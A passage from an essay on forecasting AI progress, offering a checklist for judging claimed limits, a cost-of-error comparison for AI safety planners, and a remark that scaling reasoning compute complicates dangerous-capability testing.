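But the main advances in steam came between 46 and about 70 years apart. Someone who predicted in 1800 that steam would eventually lose its lead would have been right, but the prediction wouldn't have helped anyone decide whether to build a steamship in 1840. Brooks's point about preparation is more useful for a forecast. If he is right that new technologies take decades of work, any method that takes over from today's by 2030 must already exist in some form.

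That condition is easier to meet than it sounds. Researchers had been working on reinforcement learning for decades before developers used it to train reasoning models in 2024. A switch to a new method can look sudden even when most of the work behind it is already done. For the years to 2030, looking for promising methods that already work on a small scale would therefore be more informative than studying the history of steam or Moore's law.

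### A checklist

These questions apply to any limit someone claims for AI:

1. **What would prove the claim wrong?** Write down a quantity, a value and a date. If the claimant gave none, say which ones you have added.
2. **Is it about one model, one method or the whole field?** Check the original wording, since headlines often broaden it.
3. **What supports it?** A proof, a law of physics, a cost estimate and a flattening curve need different checks. For a physical limit, find out how far current practice is from it.
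4. **Which assumptions could someone drop?** Look for people already trying, and check whether their solution uses up some other scarce resource.
5. **How often do similar limits fall within your own planning period?** Choose the class before looking at its record, and include the limits that still stand.
6. **Could progress slow without stopping?** Estimate the slower rate, which may matter more than the ceiling.
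7. **Would a different answer change your decision?** If not, there is no need to settle the argument.

### What each error costs

People who plan for AI safety can err by believing in a ceiling that doesn't exist or by dismissing a real one. In the first case, they may put off tests, safeguards and laws, and then have too little time when more capable systems arrive. In the second, they may choose quick fixes over research that would take ten years, or support restrictions that turn out to be unnecessary. Others may also be less willing to listen to them the next time.

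Whether the choice of probability affects the decision to prepare depends on how harmful each mistake would be. Suppose that being unprepared for continued progress does nine times as much harm as preparing for progress that never comes, and that preparation works. Preparing is then worthwhile if the chance of continued progress is above 10 per cent. A planner who uses the old conjectures as a reference class gets 2 per cent and does nothing, while one who uses life expectancy gets 55 per cent and prepares. If being unprepared does 99 times as much harm, the threshold falls to 1 per cent, and both should prepare.

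The calculation covers only whether the limit is broken, but getting around a limit can also change where the danger lies. If the panel is right that progress is shifting from larger training runs to longer reasoning, the size of a training run will be a worse guide to what a model can do. Tillman warns that testing for dangerous abilities becomes much harder when a model keeps improving with far more compute than it ever used on a task in training. A tester with a small budget could judge a model harmless and miss dangerous abilities that appear when someone spends a hundred times as much.
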